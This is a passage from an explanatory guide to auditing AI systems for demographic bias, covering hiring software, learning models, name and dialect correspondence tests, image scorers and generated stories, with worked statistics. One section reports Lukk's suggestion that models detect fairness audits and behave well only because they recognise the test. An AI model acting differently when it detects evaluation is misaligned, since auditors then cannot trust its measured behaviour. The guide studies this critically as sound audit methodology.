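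Testing each job separately avoids both errors but leaves fewer people in each test. One compromise is to calculate the gap within each job and then average the gaps. This correctly gives zero in the second example, but it would still miss the gaps in the first, because they cancel out. Another compromise, from the EEOC's guidelines, is to add records for the same job from a longer period.

### The pymetrics records, position by position

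Bommasani and colleagues counted a position as having adverse impact if a group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and z was at least 1.96. They left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race. That left 772 of the 1,746 positions, fewer than half, for the test on Black applicants. Of those 772, 10.62% had adverse impact.

| Applicants | Positions tested | Adverse impact before correction | After Benjamini-Hochberg |
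|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) |
| Asian | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Hispanic | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) |
| White | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) |

The correction removed nearly all the positions flagged for Hispanic applicants. Those gaps may have been due to chance, or they may have been real but in positions with too little data to confirm them. The finding for Black applicants is much more reliable, because only about four of the 82 positions that remain flagged should be false alarms.

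The corrected figure of 10.6% is safer for estimating how common adverse impact was across the vendor's business. But testing 771 other employers doesn't make one employer's result less suspicious, and the researchers note that the uncorrected results may matter just as much to the EEOC, which can choose to investigate a single employer.

Those 82 positions drew more than a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. The test has more power for positions with many Black applicants, so some positions with fewer may have had equally large gaps that did not reach statistical significance. The results therefore do not show that the models for popular jobs were worse.

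When the researchers combined positions by occupation, only architecture and engineering had ratios below 0.8, for Black and Asian applicants. In computer and mathematical jobs, the combined ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the threshold, although 8 of the 48 positions failed after correction. The pooled and separate results seem to differ mainly because pooling averages large gaps in a minority of positions with small gaps in the rest. Gaps in opposite directions probably explain little of the difference, since only four positions had adverse impact on White applicants.

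In the earlier analysis by pymetrics staff, the ratio between Black and White candidates averaged 0.93 across 52 models, with a standard deviation of 0.10. If the ratios followed a bell curve, roughly one model in ten would have been below 0.8 despite the reassuring average.

Pymetrics also tried to remove adverse impact from its models before using them. Raghavan and Kim (2026) distinguish this from how courts use adverse impact tests. A court reviews past decisions to see whether a practice deserves scrutiny, whereas a developer designs the model partly to pass the test. A model can pass on the developer's data and still fail on later applicants. Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to Lichtenberg's (2026) request for comment for *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*.

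Most applicants' records lack race, which is the largest gap in the data. Employers decided whether pymetrics could ask for it, and some applicants declined to answer. The researchers expect that they underestimated the total harm, because they could not count applicants of unknown race or test positions that had too few applicants of known race. That is reasonable for the number of people affected, but the percentages could be too high or too low if applicants who report their race fare differently from those who don't. The records also end in December 2022, a few months after pymetrics changed owners, so they may not describe the models in use today.

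### Applicants rejected everywhere

When many employers use one vendor's software, all of them may reject the same person. Bommasani and colleagues counted applicants whom the software did not recommend for any position they applied to. This happened to 10% of those who applied to four positions and 4% of those who applied to ten.

The average rejection rate was 41.8%. If every application independently had that chance of rejection, about 3% of people who applied to four positions would be rejected from all four, and about 0.02% of people who applied to ten would be rejected from all ten. The researchers used a more careful baseline, based on each position's own rejection rate, and still found more applicants rejected everywhere than it predicted. The 4% is imprecise even though the study covered 3.4 million people, because only 522 of them applied to exactly ten positions. It represents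 about 21 people, with a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 6%.

Part of the explanation is that Pymetrics stored an applicant's game results and reused them for up to 330 days, and that 42 of its models served more than one employer. Someone who applied within that period to two employers sharing a model got the same score from both.

It is harder to show that sharing a vendor caused the rest, because employers who judged applicants separately would also tend to reject the same weak candidates. Bommasani and colleagues compared their results with the experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to big US companies, in which rejections matched the independent baseline. But the experimenters had designed those résumés to be equally appealing, so employers had few weak candidates to agree on. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of applicants' quality.

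At the researchers' request, pymetrics also ran 495 models on a random sample of applicants, which produced results for 939 people. Each person got a recommendation from at least 52 models. An applicant would have to apply to 25 positions similar to those they had chosen to bring the chance of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

### An audit of software that tracks learning

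Knowledge-tracing models predict whether a student will answer the next question correctly, and teaching programs use the predictions to decide what the student should practise. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, audited four of these models on two datasets. One has 15.9 million answers to maths questions on Eedi, a learning platform, and the other has about 167,000 assessment results from Britain's Open University.

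The researchers measured gaps with ABROCA. A model has a true positive rate and a false positive rate at every threshold, and plotting one against the other gives its ROC curve. ABROCA is the area between the curves for two groups:

ABROCA = ∫ |ROC₁(t) − ROC₂(t)| dt, for t from 0 to 1

The measured gap between the curves is 0 if they are identical. Because it can't be negative, chance pushes it upwards, and small groups will show a gap even when none exists. The researchers therefore shuffled the group labels among students 200 times and checked how often the shuffled data gave a gap as large as the real one.

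On Eedi, all four models predicted less accurately for students eligible for free school meals or similar support, a common sign of poverty in Britain. The gap was 0.018 for three models and 0.023 for the most accurate one, AKT. The confidence intervals for AKT and the others overlap, but every model made predictions for the same students, so the researchers could resample students and compare two models on each sample. AKT's gap was 0.005 larger than that of one other model, with an interval from 0.0025 to 0.0068, which excludes zero. When the researchers removed AKT's estimates of question difficulty, its accuracy and its gap both fell to about the level of the others.

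The average over all of mathematics again hid larger gaps on individual skills. AKT's gap on the worst of 195 skills was 0.122, more than five times its overall figure. Part of this difference is due to chance, since shuffled labels gave a typical gap of 0.018 on a single skill, and the largest of 195 noisy estimates is likely to be too high. After Benjamini-Hochberg correction, 39 skills still had significant gaps. Dang and colleagues treat 39 as an upper bound, because for this test they shuffled individual answers as if each came from a different student.

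The correction also changed the conclusions about the Open University data. All four models appeared to predict differently for older and younger students, with p-values of 0.035 or less, but none of these effects remained significant after correction across the audit's 44 tests. The gender gap remained significant for three of the four models. The correction was harsher than necessary because the audit used only 200 shuffles. With 200 shuffles the smallest possible p-value is 1/201, or about 0.005, but the first Benjamini-Hochberg limit for 44 tests is 0.001, so a single real gap could not have passed on its own, however large it was. Running several thousand shuffles would have fixed this.

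Corrections for multiple testing don't account for the choices an auditor makes before testing. The Open University's pass mark is 40, but so many students pass that Dang and colleagues counted an answer as correct only at 70 or above. At that threshold, they found a gender gap but no gap between richer and poorer areas. At 40, both gaps were significant for every model before correction for multiple testing. At 60, the gender gap was not significant for any model.

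## Testing a model by changing only a name, face or accent

An auditor can run a correspondence test, which changes only a signal of group membership, such as a name, and keeps everything else the same to see whether the model responds to that signal. The method suits language models well because a model can assess one résumé under 40 names within minutes, whereas researchers who tested employers had to deceive them and wait for callbacks.

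### How to run the test

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five recent models on hiring, lending and triage (deciding which emergency patients need urgent care). Their design shows the usual steps:

1. Collect base profiles that give no sign of race or sex. They took 12 for each domain from a public set of résumés, credit files and descriptions of emergency patients.
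2. Choose names that people associate with a group. They used 40 pairs of first and last names, five for each combination of four racial groups and two sexes.
3. Put every name on every profile. This *full crossing* gives 12 × 40 = 480 applications per domain, and no group gets stronger applications than another.
4. Fix the question and the form of the answer. Each model rated applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked applications in sets of four.
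5. Rotate the order of candidates, so that each group comes first equally often.
6. Decide how to repeat the test. They set the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, to 0. Asking the same question again would then add little, so the repetition came from using many profiles and names. At a higher temperature, an auditor should send each application several times.
7. Compare the answers for the same profile under different names, and check that no single name or profile produces the result.

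Ranking needs extra care. If four applications are identical except for the names, the purpose of the request is obvious. The alternative is to rank profiles of different quality, but then the auditor has to balance quality and order across the groups. Four requests are enough to do this. In the table, the number in brackets is the candidate's place in the list:

| Request | Strongest profile | Second | Third | Weakest |
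|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | White (1) | Black (2) | Hispanic (3) | Asian (4) |
| 2 | Black (3) | White (4) | Asian (1) | Hispanic (2) |
| 3 | Hispanic (4) | Asian (3) | White (2) | Black (1) |
| 4 | Asian (2) | Hispanic (1) | Black (4) | White (3) |

Each group appears once at every level of quality and once in every place in the list. If quality and place each add a fixed amount to a candidate's rank, their effects cancel out when the groups' average ranks are compared, and any remaining difference comes from the names or from chance.

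### What a name signals besides race

The names in that study came from a database described in Elder and Hayes (2023), *Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names*. They collected ratings of perceived race for 1,000 first names and 21 last names, and ratings of 26 other traits for 336 of the first names. The other traits matter because names signal more than race. Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, using five surveys of about 11,500 people in total. Johfre tested 228 American names and found that most of them strongly signal age, and that people are much more likely to perceive older-sounding names as White than as Black. People are also bad at guessing age from a name, so an auditor can't use birth records to match names on perceived age.

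A model that prefers the White names may therefore be responding to class or age. In *An empirical justification for the use of racially distinctive names*, Butler and Homola defend the practice with an audit that used many aliases to test whether responses depended on something other than race. But they studied how people respond, and a language model may have learned different associations.

A test that uses distinctively Black names can't show how a model treats the many Black Americans who have names such as Smith.

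Some groups have no suitable names. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) found no established list of names that signal both a race and a non-binary gender, so it used unisex names such as Jordan and Amari. A model may read these as men's or women's names.

An auditor has to test a model's decisions directly, because its associations between names and status may not predict them. According to *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026), a model that links a surname to an elite university may not favour that surname when it chooses between applicants.

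Auditors can also state a person's race outright or signal it through dialect. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared these signals on three tasks and three models. A single signal gave a result in the opposite direction from the majority of signals in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender. Names rarely did this, but dialect did in six of the nine combinations of task and model. The majority result isn't necessarily right, and dialect may be the more realistic signal, since many people write to a chatbot without giving a name.

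Dialect is harder to isolate because rewriting a sentence in another dialect changes its words, but it still deserves testing. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann et al., 2024) found that models described African Americans positively when asked directly, but made much more negative associations with African American English. In November 2026, Dalhousie News reported in *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* that language models still attach different stereotypes to different English dialects.

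### Why earlier audits disagreed

Early tests of language models reached opposite conclusions. A 2023 audit of Claude 2.0 and a 2024 audit of 11 models found that the models favoured women and ethnic minorities. Four other studies, all from 2024, found that models penalised the same groups, and some of these studies tested the same models. In a University of Washington study, three models ranking résumés favoured White-associated names 85% of the time and female-associated names only 11% of the time. In one study, the same models preferred women when choosing among job candidates but assigned them lower salaries when assessing one person at a time.

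Those models are now obsolete, and the direction of the bias may have changed since. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran the same hiring test on 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They wrote 24,024 pairs of applications to real US job postings. The two applications in each pair differed only in whether the name was distinctively Black or White. The model assessed each application separately and answered yes or no to offering a phone interview.

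Pairs that get the same answer twice don't help to measure a gap, so the researchers used McNemar's test, which looks only at the others. If b is the number of pairs in which only the White name got a yes, and c the number in which only the Black name did, then

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

A χ² value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the only 2023 model, b was 953 and c was 443, so χ² = 509² / 1,396, or about 186. The gap was 510 / 24,024 = 2.1 percentage points in favour of White names. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. Nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, although two of those results were no longer significant after correction for multiple testing. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, while most of the later models favoured women.

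Gao and colleagues think that developers' later training pushed the models away from the bias in their original data. That is plausible, but the study didn't test it, and a single 2023 model can't represent a generation. The newer models also show no steady trend. The largest gap in favour of Black names came from a small Llama model released in July 2024, while a larger Llama model released that November showed no significant gap.

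Added instructions can also change the direction of the bias. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) wrote 65 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, and varied the person's race and sex in each. They also asked every question with both removed, which gave them a baseline that most audits lack. Without one, comparing groups can't show whether a model favored one group or disfavored another.

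Both models, GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model, favoured Black people on average. Telling the models not to discriminate reduced the average bias but moved individual answers further from the baseline. The researchers measured this distance in logits, the logarithm of the odds of a yes. For GPT-4.1, the distance rose from 3.85 to 4.85, and to 9.24 when they asked the model to estimate its answer as if it didn't know the person's race and sex. In a scholarship decision, GPT-4.1 favoured men by 0.67 logits before that last instruction and women by 1.95 after it. An auditor should therefore test the exact instructions that a deployed system uses, including any warning against bias.

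### Rating, ranking and dividing money

In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) proposed that the format of the question explains much of the disagreement. Lukk wrote 600 requests for help with rent, medical bills or education, modelled on appeals from the fundraising site GoFundMe, and gave them to 14 models in several formats. The models rated single requests from 1 to 5, ranked sets of up to five, and divided $10,000 among the people in a set.

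When the models rated requests one at a time, Black claimants scored on average 0.09 points higher than White claimants, Hispanic claimants 0.06 higher and Asian claimants 0.05 higher. When the models ranked requests side by side, Asian claimants came on average 0.067 places below White claimants. These differences are tiny. Giving one Black claimant in 11 an extra point would produce the 0.09-point gap, and moving one Asian claimant in 15 down a place would produce the 0.067-place gap.

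The reversal is also narrower than the study's summary suggests. Black claimants lost their advantage in the rankings but weren't penalised, and the interval for Hispanic claimants included zero. Only Asian claimants clearly went from an advantage to a penalty, and the lower bound of the interval for their advantage was 0.005 points.

When models divided money among requests that were identical apart from names that signalled race, the typical model split it equally every time. When the requests also described different situations, it split the money equally only 2% of the time, and the average racial gap rose from $36 to $121. Lukk concludes that tests with identical cases understate bias.

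Some of that rise is probably noise, though. The averages ignore the direction of each model's gap, so random variation can only push them up, and there is none when everyone gets the same amount. The reason for a person's need mattered much more than their name. For example, people who had lost a job through no fault of their own got $469 more than people who had caused their own difficulty.

### A larger test in hiring, lending and triage

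Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the reversal would appear in decisions that regulators care about. They sent 40,726 requests to two models with downloadable weights, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3, and three without, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra. Their main test, chosen before they collected any data, was whether the gap between Black and White job applicants changed between rating and ranking. They found no such change. The estimated change was 0.01 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.17.

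They also planned 36 comparisons across three domains and three formats, testing Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants against White applicants, and women against men. None showed a significant difference after Benjamini-Hochberg correction. In the yes-or-no hiring decisions, the gap between Black and White applicants was 0.2 percentage points and almost certainly no more than 0.5. Gao and colleagues had found gaps of up to 3 points in other models.

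In the ratings, Black applicants scored slightly higher in hiring and lending, and both intervals exclude zero. The lending result has a p-value of about 0.002, calculated from its published interval. It misses significance only because, after correction for multiple tests, the limit for the smallest of 36 p-values is 0.05 / 36, or 0.0014. These models may well have a small preference for Black applicants when they rate one application at a time, about half as large as the one Lukk found.

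| Domain | Black–White rating gap, in points | Smallest rating gap the test could reliably detect | Smallest ranking gap, in places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 0.047 (0.002 to 0.092) | 0.064 | 0.251, or 0.074 with extra data |
| Lending | 0.045 (0.016 to 0.074) | 0.042 | 0.132 |
| Triage | 0.003 (−0.015 to 0.021) | 0.026 | 0.232 |

An auditor needs an *equivalence test* to rule out a gap of a given size. The auditor chooses in advance the smallest gap that would matter, then checks whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies within that margin. Vohra and Ravikiran used Lukk's gaps as their margins, 0.090 points for ratings and 0.067 places for rankings.

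The original hiring rankings were too imprecise to pass, so the researchers collected 600 more sets of four applications. The Black–White gap was then 0.008 places with a standard error of 0.027, which gives a 90% interval of

0.008 ± 1.645 × 0.027 = −0.036 to 0.052

This lies within the margin, so the test rules out a ranking gap of the size Lukk reported, at least for Black applicants in hiring. The researchers disclosed that they decided to collect the extra data after seeing the first estimate. Ratings passed in all three domains. Rankings in lending and triage did not, because the test could reliably detect only gaps of at least 0.132 places in lending and 0.232 in triage. A penalty as large as the one Lukk reported could therefore exist in either domain.

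### Planting a gap to see if the audit finds it

An audit that finds nothing may be broken. To check theirs, Vohra and Ravikiran put disparities of known size into the triage rankings and ran their usual analysis:

| Planted disparity | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

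The estimates grow with the planted disparity, so the analysis works. But it couldn't distinguish the two smaller disparities from zero, and the disputed effects are about the same size. An auditor learns the most from planting a disparity as small as the gap they hope to rule out.

Vohra and Ravikiran also gave Lukk's original requests to their five models. The estimates were in the same direction as Lukk's, with a higher rating for Black claimants and a lower rank for Asian ones, but both intervals included zero. The effect may come from charitable appeals in general or from the way Lukk wrote them. Vohra and Ravikiran also allowed ties in the rankings. A model that has to put equal candidates in order may use a preference it would not otherwise show, so their result doesn't rule out a reversal under forced ranking.

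### Order effects and recognisable tests

In the rankings of mixed profiles, the candidate listed first gained 0.11 places, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest demographic effect in the same rankings was 0.049 standard deviations. The difference between the two is uncertain, so the order effect may not be larger. But an auditor who always listed the White candidate first could mistake the order effect for a racial gap bigger than the one Lukk found.

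Vohra and Ravikiran also asked each model, in a new session, to identify the purpose of the request it had received earlier, once with a list of possible purposes and once without. Some of their sets contained names from only one group, so those sets can't reveal racial bias.

| Applications in the set | Described as a fairness test, options given | Described as one unprompted | All four tied |
|---|---|---|---|
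| Identical, names from four racial groups | 100% | 89% | 100% |
| Identical, different hobby or neighbourhood | 100% | 89% | 100% |
| Different quality, names from four racial groups | 70% | 2% | 0% |
| Different quality, names from one group | 74% | 5% | 0% |

Listing "a test of fairness" among the options evidently prompts models to choose it, since the figure was 74% for sets with no racial contrast and 70% for disguised tests. The 70% therefore doesn't show that models recognise a disguised test. The unprompted figures are probably closer to the truth for disguised sets.

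Lukk suggested that models split equally because they detect the audit and then behave well. The second row complicates this explanation, because the models also tied applicants who differed only in a hobby, where there was no racial bias to hide. A tie may be the right answer for identical applications. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because the models recognise these sets as tests and the applications are also identical. Either way, the ties can't show how a model would choose between real applicants, who are never identical.

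### What a photo edit changes

Changing only a person's apparent race in a photograph is much harder than changing only the name on a résumé. If an auditor asks an image generator for the same portrait with darker skin, the lighting, pose and background usually change too.

*Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (Xu, 2026) shows how badly this can mislead. Xu audited four programs that score picture quality. Developers use them to filter training data and to choose among generated images, so a program that scored lighter skin higher could affect both. Xu lightened or darkened only the skin in each picture and compared the new score with the original.

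The image scorer LAION-Aesthetics strongly favoured darker skin on 54 generated faces. When it was used to pick the best of four pictures, the skin in the chosen pictures was about one step darker on the six-step scale that dermatologists use. On photographs of 210 real people, it favoured lighter skin, but less than a sixth as strongly, and the effect on which pictures were chosen disappeared. Mainly, it scored the unedited photographs higher than both the lighter and darker versions.

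As a placebo, like the hobby in the résumé tests, Xu then made the same change in brightness to everything except the skin. The LAION-Aesthetics score fell by a similar amount, so the editing probably caused the earlier drop, not the skin colour.

Across the four scorers, effects clearly reversed direction in four of 12 comparisons between generated and real faces, and three of those reversals came from one scorer. For another scorer, PickScore, the effects on real faces were mostly in the same direction as on generated faces but smaller.

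Xu gives three conditions for an edit to isolate an attribute: the edit must change nothing else in the picture, it must be reversible and add no distortion, and the auditor must be able to measure the attribute reliably. Skin lightness met all three conditions, but body width met none, because stretching a torso distorts the picture, and the scores followed the amount of distortion rather than the width.

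Changing only the lightness of a person's skin doesn't change their apparent race, which also depends on hair and facial features. Xu cites a 2026 study by Abdel Magid and colleagues that compared matched sets of faces from different racial groups. When Abdel Magid's team used two of the same scorers to steer an image generator, more than 80% of the Black people in its pictures came to look White. The two studies don't contradict each other, because one changed skin lightness and the other changed apparent race.

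### What a new voice changes

Using a second speaker to change the accent also changes the pitch, pace and recording. The software may also mishear some accents more often. Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025) reports that major speech-to-text systems make far more errors for Black speakers than for White ones. If a voice assistant gives someone worse advice, the cause may be a misheard question rather than the model's judgement. The speaker is worse off either way, but better transcription would fix only the mishearing, so an auditor should check the transcripts for each accent before blaming the model's judgement.

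The answer format matters for voices as well. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) compared the advice that speech models gave to people with different accents, using another language model as the judge. In direct comparisons, advice to speakers with an Eastern European accent lost to advice for every other accent, winning only 31.6% of the time. When the judge picked the best and worst answers from larger sets, no accent differed significantly from mainstream US English. The gap was in how helpful the advice was rather than how polite, since 88% of comparisons for respectfulness ended in a tie.

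Real recordings avoid the flaws of artificial voices, but they make it harder to hold everything else constant. *VIBE* (2026) used real speech and repeated its accent test on a second collection of recordings, with different accents and sentences. The models ranked similarly by bias in both collections (a rank correlation of 0.76), which makes it unlikely that a few odd recordings produced the result. However, the second collection had only 24 speakers.

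*Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) tested nine models on spoken questions and found them fairly insensitive to the speaker's demographics but highly sensitive to language and to the order of the answer options.

An auditor can test the effect of a speaker's appearance by keeping the recording and changing only the face. In *Visual Interference in Speech Evaluation*, Kim, Yoo and colleagues paired identical recordings of native speakers with different faces and asked models to judge the speakers' language skills. The effect of the face differed between English and Korean, so a test in one language wouldn't have been enough.

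### Mistakes inside a controlled test

An auditor can easily lose full crossing when running a smaller follow-up. Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their rating instructions and tried them on part of the hiring sample. Black applicants scored 0.42 points lower than White ones, a gap about nine times as large as in the main test and in the opposite direction. This happened because the rule that assigned names to the smaller sample had put more of the Black names on weak résumés, not because of the new wording. Under the original wording, the résumés with Black names had averaged 2.96 and those with White names 3.39. The gap vanished when the researchers assigned the names evenly. Any audit that reports results for part of its sample should publish this kind of check.

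Their study didn't measure whether the models associated the names with a race. A model that doesn't make this association will treat all the names alike and appear unbiased. An auditor can check for the association by asking the model, in a separate session, which group each name suggests. The auditor can also repeat the test with a second signal, such as an explicit statement of race.

The settings should also match those of the system in use. Many companies leave a model's step-by-step reasoning on, but Vohra and Ravikiran turned it off where they could. When they turned it on for two models, the rating advantage for Black job applicants fell from 0.075 points to 0.009. Having the models submit decisions through a software function instead of as text made no detectable difference.

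Deleting names from résumés may not be enough to prevent bias. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites evidence from nine models that a résumé's prose can reveal demographic identity even after identifying details have been removed. The same problem could affect the similar method that Christian and Mazor recommend, in which a fresh copy of the model decides without seeing race or sex. A test that changes only the name would miss any bias caused by these clues in the prose, as it would have missed the gaps at pymetrics.

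## Auditing free text, generated images and benchmark answers

An auditor of generated stories or portraits counts how often each demographic group appears, because these outputs contain no yes-or-no decision to compare across groups. The auditor writes prompts that don't specify the sensitive attribute, such as "a lawyer", and runs each one many times to estimate each group's share of the outputs. Annotators or a classifier label who appears in each output. The auditor then chooses a *comparison distribution*, the group shares that the outputs ought to match, and tests whether the outputs differ from it by more than chance would produce.

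Suppose a generator draws 100 lawyers and 10 of them look Black. Only the generator's share comes from a sample, so the z-test becomes

z = (s − q) / √[ q(1 − q) / n ]

Here s is the group's share of the outputs, q is its share in the comparison distribution and n is the number of outputs.

| Comparison | Expected Black share | z | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| US lawyers | 5% | 2.29 | Too many |
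| US population | About 13% | −0.89 | No clear difference |
| Equal shares for four racial groups | 25% | −3.46 | Too few |

An auditor could reach three different verdicts from the same 100 pictures, and more pictures wouldn't settle which is right. Pictures that match the profession's current makeup reproduce the effects of whatever has kept Black people out of it, while equal shares would mislead someone who wanted to know what the profession looks like. Mucher and colleagues, who cite the 5% figure, decline to choose a standard. They publish how far the results are from census figures and let a school or company decide whether it wants accuracy or a more equal picture. That is reasonable for a tool with many buyers, but an auditor who must give a verdict has to choose a standard.

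### Race in generated portraits

Mucher and colleagues gave 150 prompts to three image generators, Imagen 4 Fast, Flux Schnell and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, and collected 100 pictures per prompt from each. No prompt mentioned race, but 50 named an occupation, 50 a place in the United States and 50 a surname, all of which can act as proxies for race. Every prompt also asked for an ID-style portrait of one person facing the camera. This made the pictures easier to label, but an audit of portraits can't show which roles the generators give to people of different races in scenes with several people.

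Gemini labelled the race of each person, and two of the researchers checked 300 pictures. Kappa averaged 0.715 between Gemini and the researchers and was 0.786 between the two researchers. Kappa was only 0.463 for the Hispanic category, and Gemini often chose Hispanic for people the researchers had labelled White. The results for Hispanic people therefore deserve less weight than the others.

To summarise each prompt in one number, the researchers used *total variation distance* (TVD):

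TVD = ½ × Σ |P(r) − Q(r)|

P(r) is the share of group r in the pictures, and Q(r) is its share in the census data for that occupation, place or surname. If the pictures are 80% White and 20% Black, and the census shares are 60% and 40%, TVD is ½ × (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2. The pictures would match the census if one in five showed a Black person instead of a White person.

| Generator | All prompts | Places | Occupations | Surnames |
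|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flux Schnell | 0.310 | 0.299 | 0.330 | 0.302 |
| Imagen 4 Fast | 0.312 | 0.325 | 0.313 | 0.299 |
| Stable Diffusion | 0.452 | 0.412 | 0.420 | 0.523 |

A generator that drew people at random in the proportions of the US population would still average a TVD of about 0.06 over 100 pictures. The distances in the table are far larger, though the difference between Flux and Imagen is too small to matter. The averages also depend on the prompts. The researchers drew these from the occupations, places and surnames in which each racial group is most common, so they probably include more lopsided cases than ordinary users' prompts would.

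A single distance also doesn't show which groups are overrepresented or underrepresented. Compared with the US census, Flux and Imagen drew too many White people and Stable Diffusion drew too few. Stable Diffusion drew too many Asian people for prompts such as "a CEO" and too few for "a nail technician". Mucher and colleagues point out that its overall mix is closer to the world's population, in which Asian people are much more common than in the United States. So although Stable Diffusion did worst against the US census, it might do better than the others against a global standard.

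All three generators produced too few images of Black people by the US standard. Gemini classified only 172 of Imagen's roughly 15,000 pictures as showing a Black person. Imagen's share of Black people was below the census share for every prompt where the census share was above 5%, including "a person from Baltimore".

The researchers also found that, in all three generators, pictures of people classified as Black resembled one another more than pictures of other groups did. Stable Diffusion produced the widest range of skin tones even though it was the furthest from the census, so a school that chose a generator by TVD alone would miss this.

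### Caste and religion in GPT-4's stories

Seth, Choudhary and colleagues (2025) applied the same approach to text in *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* They had GPT-4 Turbo write 7,200 stories about births, weddings and deaths in four Indian states. The rituals around these events usually reveal the family's religion, and half of the prompts also asked for the main characters' caste where relevant.

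The researchers coded every story by hand. They looked up each caste in government lists, which divide people into the socially dominant General Castes, Other Backward Classes, Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes. They then compared each set of 100 stories with the state's population, using 2011 census data and a chi-square test:

χ² = Σ (Oᵢ − Eᵢ)² / Eᵢ

Oᵢ is the number of stories about group i, and Eᵢ is the number expected from its share of the population. Suppose the four groups make up 30%, 40%, 20% and 10% of a state but appear in 75, 15, 8 and 2 of 100 stories. Then χ² is 67.5 + 15.6 + 7.2 + 6.4 = 96.7. With four groups, anything above 7.8 is significant at the 5% level.

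In birth stories, the share of General Castes exceeded their share of the population in all four states, by 34 percentage points in Odisha up to 54 in Uttar Pradesh. In death stories, the excess ranged from 23 points in Tamil Nadu to 57 in Uttar Pradesh. Hindus were overrepresented in every state and for every ritual.

Those figures come from prompts that didn't include the model's earlier stories. Seth and colleagues also tried including them and asking for "another" or "a different" one, with inconsistent results. Asking for another birth story pushed General Castes below their population share in Rajasthan and Odisha, but they remained heavily overrepresented in Uttar Pradesh. Hindu stories remained overrepresented everywhere except Odisha. An audit that only counted groups would have recorded the Odisha results as an improvement, even though many of the new stories there described rituals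 only as "tribal" without naming a tribe, and the state had the most invented caste names, at 18.2%.

The chi-square test is less reliable for these later prompts because it assumes that the stories are independent, and the model generated each one with the earlier ones in its context. The researchers also did not correct for the dozens of tests they ran. The main result still holds, because an excess of 34 points or more in 100 independent stories is far larger than chance would produce.

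The wedding stories show again how much depends on the comparison. The researchers expected GPT-4 to neglect marriages between castes, which many Indian families still oppose, but its stories contained far more of them than occur in reality. They then calculated how common such marriages would be if each partner's caste were an independent random draw from the state's population:

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the population share of caste group i. The stories came fairly close to this rate. GPT-4 may simply have picked the two castes separately, so the excess isn't good evidence that it favours such marriages.

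Repeating a prompt 100 times also shows whether a model always writes about the largest group or varies its characters in proportion to the population. A single answer can't show this, because both kinds of model will often write about the largest group in their first story. Seth and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 exaggerates whatever majority existed in its training data, but they did not have that data to check.

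### Authors whom models leave out

An auditor can avoid choosing a population standard by matching the groups beforehand and expecting equal treatment. Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models* to test whether models credit authors equally for their words. Models recognise famous authors more often, so the researchers matched authors across groups by the number of Google results for their names. One of their two datasets has 7,964 quotations from equal numbers of Black and White men and women. The other has 7,656 quotations from Black, White, Asian and Latino authors.

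The researchers asked 11 models directly who wrote each quotation. Even GPT-5.1 was right only 26.7% of the time on the first dataset, and its accuracy was about 10 points higher for White men than for any other group. The researchers then asked for the context in which each quotation was written, without mentioning the author, and counted how often the model named nobody. Finally, they repeated that request with five quotations and their authors attached, including the correct one, and counted how often the model still failed to name the right person.

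| Author | GPT-5.1, names nobody | GPT-5.1, misses the supplied author | Llama-4 Maverick, names nobody | Llama-4 Maverick, misses the supplied author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 47.1% | 3.6% | 29.1% | 15.1% |
| White women | 60.3% | 3.6% | 40.7% | 20.7% |
| Black men | 59.8% | 4.6% | 37.4% | 21.1% |
| Black women | 63.9% | 3.9% | 42.1% | 25.6% |

Across the 11 models, the rate of naming nobody averaged 15 points higher for Black women than for White men. Berman and colleagues call this "suppression" and distinguish it from not knowing the answer. Giving the models the authors' names allows a rough check of that distinction. With the names supplied, GPT-5.1's gap between White men and Black women fell from 16.8 points to 0.3, which suggests that it had mostly left out authors it didn't recognise. Llama-4 Maverick's gap fell only from 13.0 points to 10.5, so it often failed to credit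 Black women even when given their names.

The check isn't perfect, because listing quotations with their authors is also a cue that authorship matters. The gap also didn't close in every case. On the second dataset, GPT-5.1 missed the supplied author 12.1% of the time for Asian authors and 4.2% for White ones.

Matching authors by fame doesn't control for how well known each quotation is. If White men's quotations circulate more widely than those of equally well-known Black women, they will appear more often in models' training data. This would explain part of the gap in accuracy, but not why a model omits a name it has just been given.

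### Whether ChatGPT's answers depend on the user's name

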